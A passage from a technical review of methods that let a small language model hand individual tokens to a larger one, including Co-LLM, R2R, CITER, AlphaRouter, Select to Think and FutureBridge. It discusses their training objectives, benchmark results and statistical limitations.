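The posterior also controls how strongly the controller trains on the token. The controller's prediction receives a share $1-r$ of the usual gradient, or 40% in the example with "rel". Mozannar, Lang and colleagues contrast their loss with an earlier one by Madras and colleagues, which takes the logarithms first and then weights them by $1-d$ and $d$. Under that loss, the controller's share would be 80%, no matter how well the assistant predicts the token. With the sum inside the logarithm, the controller can use less of its limited capacity on tokens that the assistant predicts well.

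Shen and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that the small model might get better on its own if it can leave difficult tokens to the assistant. When they prevented a trained controller from calling the assistant, it scored 33.0% on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, and 6.4% on MATH. An ordinary Llama-7B trained on the same data scored 34.5% and 7.6%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, so Co-LLM training at least seems to do little harm.

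### From the formula to a working controller

Co-LLM adds only a few thousand parameters to a 7-billion-parameter controller. At each position a language model computes its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the prefix, and its last layer turns this into logits. Co-LLM also multiplies each number in the hidden state by a new weight and adds up the results to get $s$. The published code, clinicalml's *Co-LLM*, stores the deferral logit as an extra entry at the end of the vocabulary and separates it from the rest before computing token probabilities.

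To initialize these new weights, Shen and colleagues compare both models' top tokens with each token of the correct answer. A position gets the pseudo-label 1 if only the assistant's top token is right, and 0 otherwise. They first train only the new weights on these pseudo-labels, then drop the labels and train the weights and the whole controller together to increase $\log m$. They report that this initialization helps the controller begin collaborating quickly, as one would expect, since the gradient is small when the prior is low.

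Only the small model is trained; the assistant stays fixed. Because every training prefix comes from a correct answer, the assistant's probabilities for the correct tokens never change, so the code computes them once and saves them. Shen and colleagues needed about two hours to train on the 7,473 examples of GSM8K, mostly using four A100 processors.

The drawback is that the controller trains only on prefixes without mistakes, but in use it continues text that two imperfect models wrote.

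When writing an answer, the controller defers whenever the deferral probability $d$ exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues search for this threshold because the quality of the answers in early tests depended heavily on it. A threshold of 0.5 would make the pair follow whichever writer is more likely, but it may not be best, because the training objective describes a pair that draws its writers at random, while the program makes a yes-or-no choice. They let the controller answer a set of validation questions, kept separate from the test, and record $d$ at each token. The candidate thresholds are the lowest value, the highest and nine evenly spaced percentiles between them. The pair then answers the validation questions with each candidate, and Shen and colleagues use the best-scoring one in the test.

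The validation sets have only 50 questions for GSM8K, 60 for MATH and 20 for BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. With 50 questions, one answer changes the score by two percentage points, so the search could easily pick a threshold that scored well by chance.

### Results with a maths specialist

Shen and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task. The table reports percentages of correct answers. "Tuned" means trained on the task's own examples, and the assistants in the Co-LLM pairs are untuned. All the models date from 2023.

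| System | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-34B, untuned | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama-7B, tuned | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Llemma-7B, tuned | 43.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama-70B, tuned | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| Best proxy tuning (Llemma-34B with a Llemma-7B pair) | 58.5 | 23.7 |
| Co-LLM: Llama-7B with Llemma-7B | 40.0 | 17.2 |
| Co-LLM: Llama-7B with Llemma-34B | 43.5 | 24.5 |

On MATH, Llama-7B and Llemma-34B together scored more than three times as high as the tuned Llama-7B and twice as high as the tuned Llama-70B. These gaps are too large to be due to chance on a test of 750 questions. On GSM8K, the pair did worse than the tuned Llama-70B and much worse than the best proxy tuning, which steers the large model using the difference between two small ones.

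The GSM8K figures are less certain because Shen and colleagues tested only 200 questions. A score of 43.5% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, the amount it would typically vary with a different sample. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, or somewhat less if the systems tend to succeed on the same questions. The 15-point deficit against proxy tuning is too large to be noise. The 9-point deficit against Llama-70B is probably real too, but that is less certain. Training may also have favoured the small models, because Shen and colleagues tuned all of Llama-7B but tuned Llama-70B with QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small add-on to a compressed model.

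The MATH result is harder to interpret. Llemma-34B wrote about 80% of the tokens at the chosen threshold, so it gave the smaller Llama-7B much more than occasional help. Llemma scored 6.3% on its own, but this probably understates its mathematical ability by a lot, because the model was untuned and often failed to give an answer in the requested form. The natural explanation is that Llama-7B had learned what a finished answer should look like, and that Llemma did most of the mathematics. Shen and colleagues didn't include the obvious comparison, a tuned Llemma-34B.

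Shen and colleagues did tune Llemma-7B, which has specialist maths pretraining and a fifth of the assistant's parameters, and it matched the pair on both tests within the margin of error. They welcome this result because it suggests that developers can put the expensive maths training into one large model and then train small general models to call on it. That argument is reasonable for someone who has Llemma-34B but no small maths model. For anyone who already has Llemma-7B, the pair costs far more to run and offers no clear gain in accuracy.

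The benefits were smaller in medicine. With Meditron-70B as assistant, Llama-7B averaged 35.6% over four kinds of BioASQ question, compared with 33.0% for the tuned Llama-7B and 33.7% for Meditron-70B alone. On questions that ask for a single name or number, the pair got 20 of 93 right, while the tuned Llama-7B got 22.

### Does the learned choice matter?

The most informative experiments use Llama-7B as controller and the untuned Llama-70B as assistant, and vary only how the program chooses which model writes. The first column gives the percentage of wins on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test in which GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model.

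| How the program picks the writer | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 46.3 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| More confident model | 64.1 | 38.0 | 8.1 | 35.6 |
| Fixed labels | 56.7 | 40.0 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| Co-LLM, assistant switched off | 70.6 | 33.0 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |

Co-LLM's most impressive result for efficiency is its 45.0% on GSM8K. Only about one token in ten came from Llama-70B, the assistant model, yet accuracy was 12 points higher than without it. Proxy tuning with the same family of models reached 52.5% and was also slightly ahead on the other three tests, but it has to run the 70-billion-parameter model for every token. On AlpacaEval, the assistant added only 1.3 points to Co-LLM's score, which is within the margin of error.

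Picking the more confident model resembles the approach that Mozannar and Sontag criticised, because the controller is trained without regard to the assistant. This method did worse than Co-LLM on all four tests, even though it has more information from running both models at every position. The 7-point gap on GSM8K could be chance, but an equal gap on the larger MATH test is very unlikely to be. Confidence may be especially unreliable here because the assistant is untuned, and an untuned model can give a very high probability to a token that doesn't suit the task.

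Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, compared learned deferral with confidence thresholds more directly. They extended the theory of learned deferral to decisions about single tokens and proved that their training loss leads to the best rule given unlimited data. Then they had T5-small, a small language model, summarise news articles with help from the larger T5-base. Both models stayed fixed, and only the deferral rule varied. Measured across the whole range of deferral rates, quality was 7.6% higher with the learned rule than with random deferral, and 5.5% and 5.1% higher with two rules based on the small model's uncertainty. Rules that handed over whole summaries improved on random deferral by at most 0.4%. An ideal rule would have improved on it by 15.5%, so the learned rule achieved about half of the possible gain. The summaries had at most 20 tokens,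 so it is unclear how well the result carries over to long answers.

The fixed-labels row tests the idea of a hidden variable. Shen and colleagues modelled this version on Toolformer, which trains a model to call tools and fixes the places for the calls before training starts. They kept the same pseudo-labels throughout training and trained the controller on them alongside ordinary text prediction. The labels describe the controller's weaknesses before training, so many of them are presumably wrong once it has learned the task.

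On GSM8K, the hidden variable scored 45.0% and fixed labels scored 40.0%. With fixed labels, however, the threshold search settled on 1.00, so the controller never called the assistant, and the 40.0% is the score of a 7-billion-parameter model working alone. This counts against fixed labels, which produced no handovers worth making. It also weakens the case for Co-LLM, because a lone Llama-7B can score 40.0% after slightly different training, which shrinks the advantage of collaborating to 5 points, about one standard error. AlpacaEval gives much stronger evidence against fixed labels. There, they led to handovers for about a tenth of the tokens, and the pair won 56.7% of comparisons, far fewer than the 69.3% won by a tuned Llama-7B alone.

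Co-LLM also worked with newer models of different designs. A tuned Mistral-7B scored 51.0% on GSM8K and 13.9% on MATH, and the untuned Mixtral-8×7B scored 38.5% and 16.2%. Together they reached 57.0% and 20.0%.

In all of these experiments, Shen and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of question. *Speculate, then Collaborate* (2025) reports a rerun on four other pairs of models, each tested on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, maths, programming, common sense and truthfulness. For two pairs of Mistral models, Co-LLM's average score was 0.1 and 1.9 points above the better member's. For a pair of Llama 3 models, and for the small TinyLlama with Llama 2 Chat, it was 0.9 and 2.1 points below the better member's. An untrained rule did better than Co-LLM for all four pairs. It replaces the first model's token if the second model prefers a different one, the first model's probability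 is below 0.5, and the second model's probability is more than half the first's.

This comparison comes from a paper that promotes the competing rule. That rule also needs the assistant's prediction at every position, although it can check several positions in one run. Still, the paper's explanation is plausible: what Co-LLM learns from particular datasets transfers poorly to others. Neutral comparisons are scarce. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes Co-LLM in a library of 26 methods for combining models, but its results table has no row for Co-LLM.

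### The deferral-rate curve

Raising or lowering the threshold changes the deferral rate without retraining. On the validation sets, accuracy rose with the deferral rate and then fell, so some mixture of the two models did better than either alone. Shen and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the problem "Evaluate the expression $a^3 \cdot a^2$ if $a = 5$", using a tuned Llama-7B as controller and Llemma-34B as assistant.

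| Deferral rate | What the pair wrote | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Computed 5³ = 125 and 5² = 25, then gave the product as 125 | 125 (wrong) |
| 40% | The same steps, with the correct product | 3125 (correct) |
| 90% | Simplified the expression to $a^5$ first, then computed 5⁵ | 3125 (correct) |
| 100% | Text resembling the task's instructions | none |

Llama-7B wrote a sensible solution but could not multiply 125 by 25. At a deferral rate of 40%, Llemma did the arithmetic and the solution still followed Llama's method. At 90%, Llemma wrote most of the solution, so the method changed too. Llemma alone produced no solution, because it had not been trained to answer questions in this format.

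The right-hand end of the curve thus depends on the assistant being untuned. A tuned Llemma-34B would presumably have solved the problem alone, and accuracy might then have kept rising up to 100% deferral. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because the curves come from the same small validation sets used to choose the threshold.

Different problems can need different rates. In another example, the task is to find the centre of the ellipse $9x^2 + 72x + 4y^2 - 8y - 176 = 0$, which is (−4, 1). Llama-7B alone answered "2". At 40% the pair got the sign wrong and answered (4, 1), and at 80% it gave the correct centre. In its working at 80%, however, the pair completed the squares on the left-hand side but left 176 on the right instead of 324. This mistake doesn't affect the centre, so the answer still counts as correct on the test.

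### Where the method fails

The best threshold varies so much that users have to search for a new one for each task and each pair.

| Task | Assistant to Llama-7B | Chosen threshold | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Llama-70B | 0.80 | 10% |
| GSM8K | Llama-70B | 0.17 | 10% |
| GSM8K | Llemma-34B | 0.05 | 30% |
| MATH | Llemma-34B | 0.30 | 80% |
| MATH | Llemma-7B | 0.05 | 90% |

A threshold of 0.05 led to a deferral rate of 30% in one case and 90% in another, and a rate of 10% required thresholds of 0.17 and 0.80. A deferral probability therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks. This is inconvenient for a general assistant, which has to handle arithmetic, medicine and recipes in one conversation and can't know in advance which threshold to use.

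A bad token from the assistant can also ruin the rest of an answer. The recipe with the endless list of chopped herbs, for a Georgian meat pie called kubdari, starts normally with beef, onion and garlic. It then lists a cup of chopped parsley, a cup of chopped cilantro and a cup of chopped dill, and this repetition makes another cup of something chopped the most likely continuation. Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to assistants without enough tuning or alignment, and suggest adding a way to backtrack. Training on flawless prefixes may worsen the problem, since it gives the controller no examples of recovering from errors.

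Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, raise a more general objection to systems that only choose between the models' own predictions. Such a system is guaranteed to come close to the best possible answer only if, after every prefix, at least one of the models continues well. In their system, FusionRoute, the router is a language model, and the program adds the router's logits to those of the selected specialist. The router can then correct a specialist's mistake, although this makes the method partly a form of blending.

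Many deferrals also achieve nothing, because the assistant writes the same token that the controller would have written. Co-LLM's objective does little to prevent them. If both models give the correct token a probability of 0.9, the gradient on the deferral logit is zero. If the assistant gives it 0.99, the gradient slightly favours deferring, though the text would be the same either way. The objective has no penalty for calling the assistant, whereas the older theory allows for one. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty each time the classifier consults the expert, and Rayan and Tewari allow one for each token.

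All of FusionRoute's specialists predict punctuation and common function words about equally well, so these tokens reveal little about which specialist to choose, but they are numerous enough to dominate the training signal. Xiong and colleagues therefore train the choice of specialist only at positions where the specialists' top tokens differ. This doesn't reduce the number of calls, because FusionRoute runs one specialist for every token. A controller that could recognise in advance where the specialists differ would save calls, since it could write the remaining tokens itself.

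## Which tokens need the stronger model, and which token it should supply

When two models would write different tokens, the choice often doesn't affect the rest of the answer. For example, one model may write "Let's" and the other "Let us", and the answer continues the same way. A critical token is one whose choice changes the course of the answer. Finding one requires looking at the text that follows, because the models' predictions at a single position don't show whether their disagreement matters.

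### Separating critical tokens from harmless differences

Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Roads to Roam (R2R)*, label critical tokens automatically and train a router to predict them. Their system, R2R, combines two models from DeepSeek's R1 family, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The small one, R1-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and the large one, R1-32B, has 32 billion. The labelling has four steps, which the researchers illustrate with a problem that begins with 9999²:

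1. The large model answers the question. Its answer starts "Let's think step by step. 9999² is hard, rewrite it".
2. The small model processes this answer in a single run, which gives its own top token at every position. It agrees almost everywhere, but it would write "us" instead of "'s" after "Let", and "99" instead of "hard".
3. At each difference, the program inserts the small model's token and has the large model continue to the end of the sentence. The results are "Let us think about it step by step" and "9999² is 999801".
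4. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, acts as judge and compares each new sentence with the original. It labels the first difference neutral and the second critical.

The correct value of 9999² is 99,980,001, so a correct sentence could begin with the token "99". But after "99", the text has to state the result without any working, and even the large model then gets it wrong. The word "hard" leads to an easier method, such as rewriting 9999 as 10,000 − 1.

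The researchers labelled 7.6 million tokens from answers to about 2,000 questions. The last column below follows from their counts.

| Type of question | Tokens | Models differ | Critical | Critical share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Programming | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
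| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

Critical tokens are more than three times as common in question answering as in mathematics, mostly because the models disagree more often in question answering. A given disagreement is almost equally likely to matter in either subject. The exact percentages depend on the judge, and a stricter one would call more differences critical. They also describe text that the large model wrote. In use, the prefix contains the small model's own tokens, so the rates may differ.

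### What the labels guarantee

Stopping at the end of the sentence is a shortcut. In the ideal version, the large model continues to the end of the answer after each of the two tokens. Write $s_t$ and $l_t$ for the small and large models' top tokens, and $Q(\cdot)$ for the quality of the answer that results when the large model completes a given text. The rule for choosing the writer is then

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (small)} & \text{if } s_t = l_t \text{ or } Q(x_{<t}, s_t) = Q(x_{<t}, l_t) \\ 1 \text{ (large)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

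An answer written this way is always as good as the large model's own. Before the first token, the large model's completion is its own answer. That completion stays the same if the large model writes the next token, and the small model writes it only if the new completion is equally good. After the last token nothing remains to complete, so the finished text has the same quality as the answer at the start. The rule needs at most one comparison per position, which avoids searching through every possible assignment of tokens to models.

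Judging single sentences loses this guarantee. Two sentences can look equivalent even though one omits a condition that matters a page later, and two different sentences can lead to the same answer. The researchers accepted this because complete continuations take a lot of compute to generate, and because a small router could hardly learn to predict effects thousands of tokens away.

R2R's developers tested the shortcut on 17 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest. R1-32B had solved all 17 alone, and the pair solved 16 when the writer was chosen sentence by sentence. The developers write that the small model supplied only 3% of the tokens, but they almost certainly swapped the two models. In their data, the rule assigns 2.8% of mathematics tokens to the large model, and *Roads to Rome (R2R)*, the project's web page, describes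 a system in which the small model writes the majority. If the small model really had written only 3%, the test would show little except that the large model can solve problems it has already solved.

### A router trained on critical tokens

This procedure takes too much computation to run while answering a question, since it calls the large model far more often than letting that model write the whole answer would. R2R therefore trains a router with 56 million parameters to predict the labels from the small model alone. The small model proposes a token. The router takes that token, the small model's hidden state and its 100 highest logits, and estimates the probability that the token is critical. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the large model writes the token instead. Only about one label in twenty is "critical", so a router that never called the large model would be right about 95%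 of the time. Training gives the rarer label more weight to keep the router from learning to do this.

The table compares R2R with single models from the same family and with the best of four query routers. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The second column gives the average number of parameters used per token.

| System | Parameters (billions) | AIME (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA (%) | Average (%) |
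|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| R1-7B | 7.0 | 32 | 24 | 29 | 28 |
| R1-14B | 14.0 | 48 | 38 | 44 | 43 |
| Best query router | 14.3 | 45 | 21 | 28 | 31 |
| R2R | 5.6 | 55 | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| R1-32B | 32.0 | 57 | 45 | 46 | 50 |

R2R closed 90% of the gap between its two models, with the large model writing only 11–15% of the tokens. Its lead over the query router is too large to be luck. Its lead over R1-14B is less certain, since seven points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests amount to four of 60 problems. Still, matching R1-14B while using 40% as many parameters per token is a good result.

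Part of the gain may come from helping the small model finish. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet R1-1.5B scored 8%. Its outputs averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the 32,000 limit, which suggests that many ended before reaching an answer. All the models used greedy decoding, which encourages repetitive loops. A few tokens from a larger model could break a loop even if they contributed no mathematical insight.

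Fu, Ge and colleagues also trained a router to call the large model for every difference, neutral or critical. When adjusted to call the large model about as often as the original router, it solved 24 AIME problems (40%), compared with the original's 33 (55%). The gap is between one and two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. This supports the idea that calling the large model for neutral differences is wasteful, though a larger test would be more convincing.

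Even the original router seems to make many unnecessary calls. On AIME, the large model wrote 12.4% of the tokens, more than four times the share of critical tokens in the mathematics training data. If that share were the same on AIME, more than three-quarters of the calls would have been unnecessary. AIME problems are probably harder than the training questions, so the true proportion of unnecessary calls may be lower. According to *Roads to Rome (R2R)*, calls cluster at the beginning and end of each thought, where tokens set the direction of the reasoning or determine whether it continues. Calls are less frequent in the final reply, which mostly restates conclusions already reached.

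### Uncertainty and confident errors

A simpler trigger is the small model's uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v) \log P(v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and rises as the probabilities become more even. In R2R's training data, the small model's entropy averaged 1.70 at critical tokens and 0.45 elsewhere.

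Critical tokens are so rare that even a good signal can cause many false alarms. Suppose that 60% of critical tokens and 5% of all others exceed some entropy threshold. With 4.9% of tokens critical, only about 38% of the calls to the stronger model would be for critical tokens, and the system would still miss 40% of them.

*Select to Think* uses another measure to decide where the large model should help. It compares the two models' predictions through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

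$$D = \sum_{v} P_{\text{large}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{large}}(v)}{P_{\text{small}}(v)}$$

By default, *Select to Think* intervenes at the 1% of positions with the highest divergence. Measuring divergence requires running the large model at every position, so a version meant to work without the large model needs a trained predictor of where to intervene.

The table compares the two measures in four invented situations, each with two possible tokens, A and B. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of A and B.

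| Situation | Small model | Large model | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good words | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A is wrong, and only the small model favours it | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.38 |
| A and B differ only in style | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.65 |
| A is wrong, and both models favour it | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 would trigger a call to the stronger model only for the two equally good words. It would miss the confident error in the second row, where help would be most valuable. KL divergence catches that error but is even higher for the harmless difference in style. Neither measure detects an error that both models share, and replacing one model's top token with the other's would not correct it anyway.

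R2R's router is more likely to catch confident errors because it also uses the proposed token and the hidden state. It could learn, for instance, that the small model's digits are unreliable after a large multiplication, even when their probability is high. But it can learn to catch only the kinds of error that appear in its training data. The uncertainty information is still useful, because R2R's score on AIME fell from 55% to 47% without the logits.

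### Learning from correct tokens and correct answers

CITER, a token-level router from 2025, learns from labels that favour the small model if its token matches the next token of a correct answer. If only the large model's token matches, the label favours the large model, much as in Co-LLM's pseudo-labels. If neither matches, the two models complete the response together, and the label depends on the result. The router is then trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by rewarding good outcomes, to balance quality against the computation used by model calls.

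CITER saves computation by generating complete responses only in the third case. The drawback is that matching tokens against the reference can count an acceptable token as wrong. For example, if the reference has "Let's" and the small model writes "Let us", CITER records a failure and may learn to call the larger model where R2R's judge would consider the call unnecessary. Matching tokens also works best for short factual answers, where there are few good ways to say the same thing.

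R2R has a different limitation because it is designed to match the large model's answer, not to improve on it. *AlphaRouter* (2026) trains its router on final answers instead. During training, it explores different continuations where the two models disagree and checks which ones lead to better answers. The continuations form a tree, and comparing branches with the same prefix shows how much a single choice contributed. For example, if three out of four continuations succeed after the large model's token but only one in four after the small model's, calling the large model at that point raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. Without such comparisons, every routing decision on the way to a correct answer would get the same credit, including the useless ones.

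The search happens only in training, and the finished router produces a single answer. *AlphaRouter* reports that some combinations of the two models reach a correct answer where the large model alone fails. This is plausible, and an example is Shen and colleagues' problem about $a^3 \cdot a^2$, which Llama-7B and Llemma-34B each failed alone but solved together. However, a tree search makes many attempts at each problem, and a large model given many attempts would also solve some problems that it fails at first. A correct path in the tree is useful only if the router can find it without searching. For the router itself, *AlphaRouter* makes the more modest claim that accuracy approaches that of much larger models.

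Rewarding correct final answers requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a numerical result. It also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In Shen and colleagues' ellipse problem, the pair of models made a mistake in the working that didn't affect the centre, and a router trained on final answers would learn to repeat whatever sequence of models produced that mistake.

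Reinforcement learning for switching between models predates these systems. Chen, Du and Mguni (2024), in *All Language Models Large and Small*, trained a switch called LONDI to choose between two versions of Google's Flan-T5 in simulated worlds that a program navigates through text. It chooses a model for each action, such as moving to another room, and each call to the large model has a price. The switch learns to maximise

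$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r_t - c\, g_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $g_t$ is 1 if the large model acts and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the price of a call, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy calls the large model whenever doing so raises the expected total reward by more than $c$. An expensive call can therefore be worthwhile even if its benefit comes many steps later, which no measure of uncertainty at the current step takes into account.

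In one task, the agent must go through a hallway to reach a workshop and build an electrical circuit. Chen, Du and Mguni also built a version with a fixed budget of calls to the large model. As the budget shrank, the remaining calls concentrated in critical places such as the hallway, because an agent that never gets past it cannot complete the task. LONDI used up to 30% less GPU capacity and still solved tasks that the small model could not solve alone. The researchers prove that a version of the method finds the best policy, but that version uses a simpler learning algorithm than their experiments do. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

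These systems all use something other than the small model's ordinary text to decide when to call the stronger model. RelayLLM instead trains the small model to write its own requests for help.

### Choosing from the small model's own candidates

When a system calls the large model, it usually writes that model's top token. *Select to Think* instead limits the choice to the small model's eight most probable tokens. The large model assigns each a probability, and the program writes the one with the highest. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter one, these eight tokens included the large model's top token at 95% of the positions where the models diverged. The small model had therefore often ranked a good token second or third instead of first.

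If the hit rate is that high, this method and ordinary deferral will write the same token at about 19 positions out of 20. The method also doesn't save any calls to the large model, which must process the prefix before it can rank the candidates. Its advantage is that the small model can then learn to make the choice itself, because a choice among eight tokens is easier to learn than the large model's probabilities over a whole vocabulary.

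Such a selector can fail in two ways. In a hit failure, the candidates don't include the large model's top token. In a selection failure, they include it, but the selector picks another token. Selection failures cannot occur when the large model ranks the candidates, because it ranks its own top token first. They can occur when the small model does the ranking, and adding candidates then reduces hit failures but makes the right token harder to pick.

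In the local version of *Select to Think*, the small model appends each of the eight candidates to the prefix and processes all eight texts together. It scores each one using the logits of reserved vocabulary entries, which never appear in ordinary text. The trained selector agreed with the large model 67% of the time on new examples. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics by 24.1% relative to greedy decoding, about as much as generating eight answers and taking the most common one. Only the small model runs when the system answers a question, so the models no longer take turns.

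A later comparison in *FutureBridge* shows how much the large model still contributes. With Qwen3-1.7B as the small model and Qwen3-32B as the large one, the small model alone averaged 37.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. The average rose to 40.2% with the local selector and to 49.1% when Qwen3-32B ranked the candidates itself. The local selector thus kept only about a quarter of the gain, though it kept over half with Qwen3-0.6B as the small model.

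### Tokens that the small model can build on

*FutureBridge* raises two objections to choosing tokens this way. One is that the small model's candidates may not include the most useful token. With a hit rate of 95% and about five calls per problem, roughly one problem in five would have at least one miss, assuming misses are independent.

The other objection also applies to ordinary deferral. After receiving a token, the small model has to continue the text alone, and the large model's top token may begin a step that the small model can't complete. R2R's labels have the same problem. The large model writes the continuation that the judge examines, so a token judged harmless might still lead to a serious error when the small model continues.

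Ideally, the system would let the small model finish the answer after each candidate, then choose a candidate that leads to a correct result. Doing this for a dozen candidates at every call would be far too slow, so *FutureBridge* trains a reranker, a network that estimates how useful each candidate would be.

To create the training data, the researchers run the small model on mathematics problems and record positions where its entropy is high. From each position the large model writes a complete solution, which the researchers keep only if the final answer is correct and the solution is long enough. They remove the first token of this solution. The tokens after it, $f_1$ to $f_H$, serve as a shared future for all the candidates, which are the top eight tokens of each model. The score of a candidate $c$ is

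$$B(c) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log P_{\text{small}}(f_h \mid x_{<t}, c, f_{<h})$$

This is the average log-likelihood of the shared future according to the small model, with $c$ in place of the missing token. The final system uses $H = 64$. A high score means the small model assigns high probability to the rest of a correct solution after $c$. Because the future is the same for every candidate, any difference in the scores comes from the candidates themselves. The reranker learns to predict these scores from the prefix and the candidate, so it needs no future text during decoding.

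### When the large model skips a step

*FutureBridge* motivates the score with cases where the large model takes a shortcut but the small model needs an explicit intermediate step. An invented example suggests that the score may handle these same cases badly.

Suppose the text so far is "3(x − 2) + 4 = 19, so". The large model solves the equation in one step, and its top token is "x", followed by "= 7". The small model would start with "3", write "3(x − 2) = 15", and then work out that x − 2 is 5 and x is 7. If it has to continue from "x =", it writes "5" because it fails to add the 2. The best next token for this small model is therefore "3".

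The shared future, however, comes from the large model's solution. Shortened to three tokens, it consists of "=", "7" and a full stop. Suppose that the small model gives these tokens the following probabilities:

| Candidate | "=" | "7" | Full stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −2.53 |

The score clearly favours "x", the shortcut. After "3", the shared future reads "3 = 7", which makes no sense, so the small model gives it a low probability. A future of 64 tokens would dilute this mismatch but not reverse it. The score is therefore inherently biased towards the large model's own token, since the future always fits that token. Another candidate can score highest only if the large model's next words still make sense after it.

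The researchers describe the score as a practical substitute for complete continuations, so they checked it against them. For pairs of candidates, they compared each method's ranking with the outcome when the small model finished the answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Ranking method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Small model's probability | 56.9% |
| Large model's probability | 61.2% |
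| Trained reranker | 68.3% |
| Score computed from the shared future | 69.7% |

The score is a better guide than the large model's probability, and the reranker keeps most of its advantage. Some of that advantage presumably comes from positions where the candidates express the same next step in different words, and the small model handles one wording better. Both methods still get about 30% of pairs wrong.

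### Results and controls

During generation, the small model calls the large model when its entropy is above the 99th percentile of entropies on a validation set, up to eight times per problem. It made an average of 4.8 calls per problem, each returning one token. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME, with Qwen3-32B as the large model.

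| What happens at a request | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-0.6B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (small model alone) | 37.3 | 22.4 |
| R2R | 47.7 | 34.7 |
| Large model writes the rest of the answer | 48.4 | 35.6 |
| Large model picks from the small model's candidates | 49.1 | 36.5 |
| Reranker picks from both models' candidates | 50.4 | 43.6 |

The R2R row tests R2R under different conditions from those its developers use. Here it had the same request rule and budget as the other token-level methods, so the large model supplied at most eight tokens per problem. In R2R's own tests, the large model wrote more than a tenth of the answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, the reranker leads the method from *Select to Think* by only 1.2 points. On each AIME contest, with three runs of 30 problems, that lead is one more correct answer out of 90.

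The lead with Qwen3-0.6B is much larger, but another row of the table makes it hard to interpret. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 87.8% with at most eight tokens from the reranker, but 76.8% when Qwen3-32B took over at the first request and finished the answer. Both methods use the same request rule, so Qwen3-32B took over in every answer that the reranker could have improved. With over fifty times as many parameters, Qwen3-32B should finish such problems more reliably than Qwen3-0.6B can with the reranker's help. The main comparison also omits Qwen3-32B's own score, which would help explain the result. These figures are weak evidence for the method until somebody reproduces them.

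Further experiments with Qwen3-1.7B varied the candidates and the ranking separately. Set side by side, four of the averages support one of the objections only in part:

| Candidates | Ranked by the large model (%) | Ranked by a trained reranker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's top eight | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| Both models' top eight | 47.2 | 50.4 |

If the candidates include the large model's own tokens, ranking by the large model selects its top token, which is ordinary deferral. This gave the worst result of the four, as one would expect if the small model often can't build on that token. But when the candidates came only from the small model, the large model's ranking did better than the reranker, possibly because the small model can usually continue from a token it proposed itself, and the large model is better at picking the right one. When the list also includes tokens unfamiliar to the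 small model, whether it can build on them matters more. The differences are only one to three points, so this explanation is tentative.

The case for including both models' candidates is stronger. Sixteen candidates from the small model alone gave an average of 48.0%, so the improvement to 50.4% doesn't come merely from a longer list. The researchers also let the small model finish the answer after each candidate, and counted how often at least one candidate led to a correct result. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least one did at 49.6% of positions with the small model's top eight tokens, 54.1% with the large model's, and 63.4% with both.

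Those figures conflict with another result in *FutureBridge*, which reports that on MATH-500 the reranker's first choice led to a correct answer at 74.4% of positions. That is impossible if at least one candidate succeeds at only 63.4% of them. The two measurements must use different sets of positions, perhaps because one excludes positions where every candidate fails. The improvement from combining the candidate lists may well be real, but the absolute percentages can't be compared.

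The last control replaces the verified solutions in the training data with worse ones and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Future used to train the reranker | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Verified solution | 50.4 |
| Solution without a check of the answer | 48.2 |
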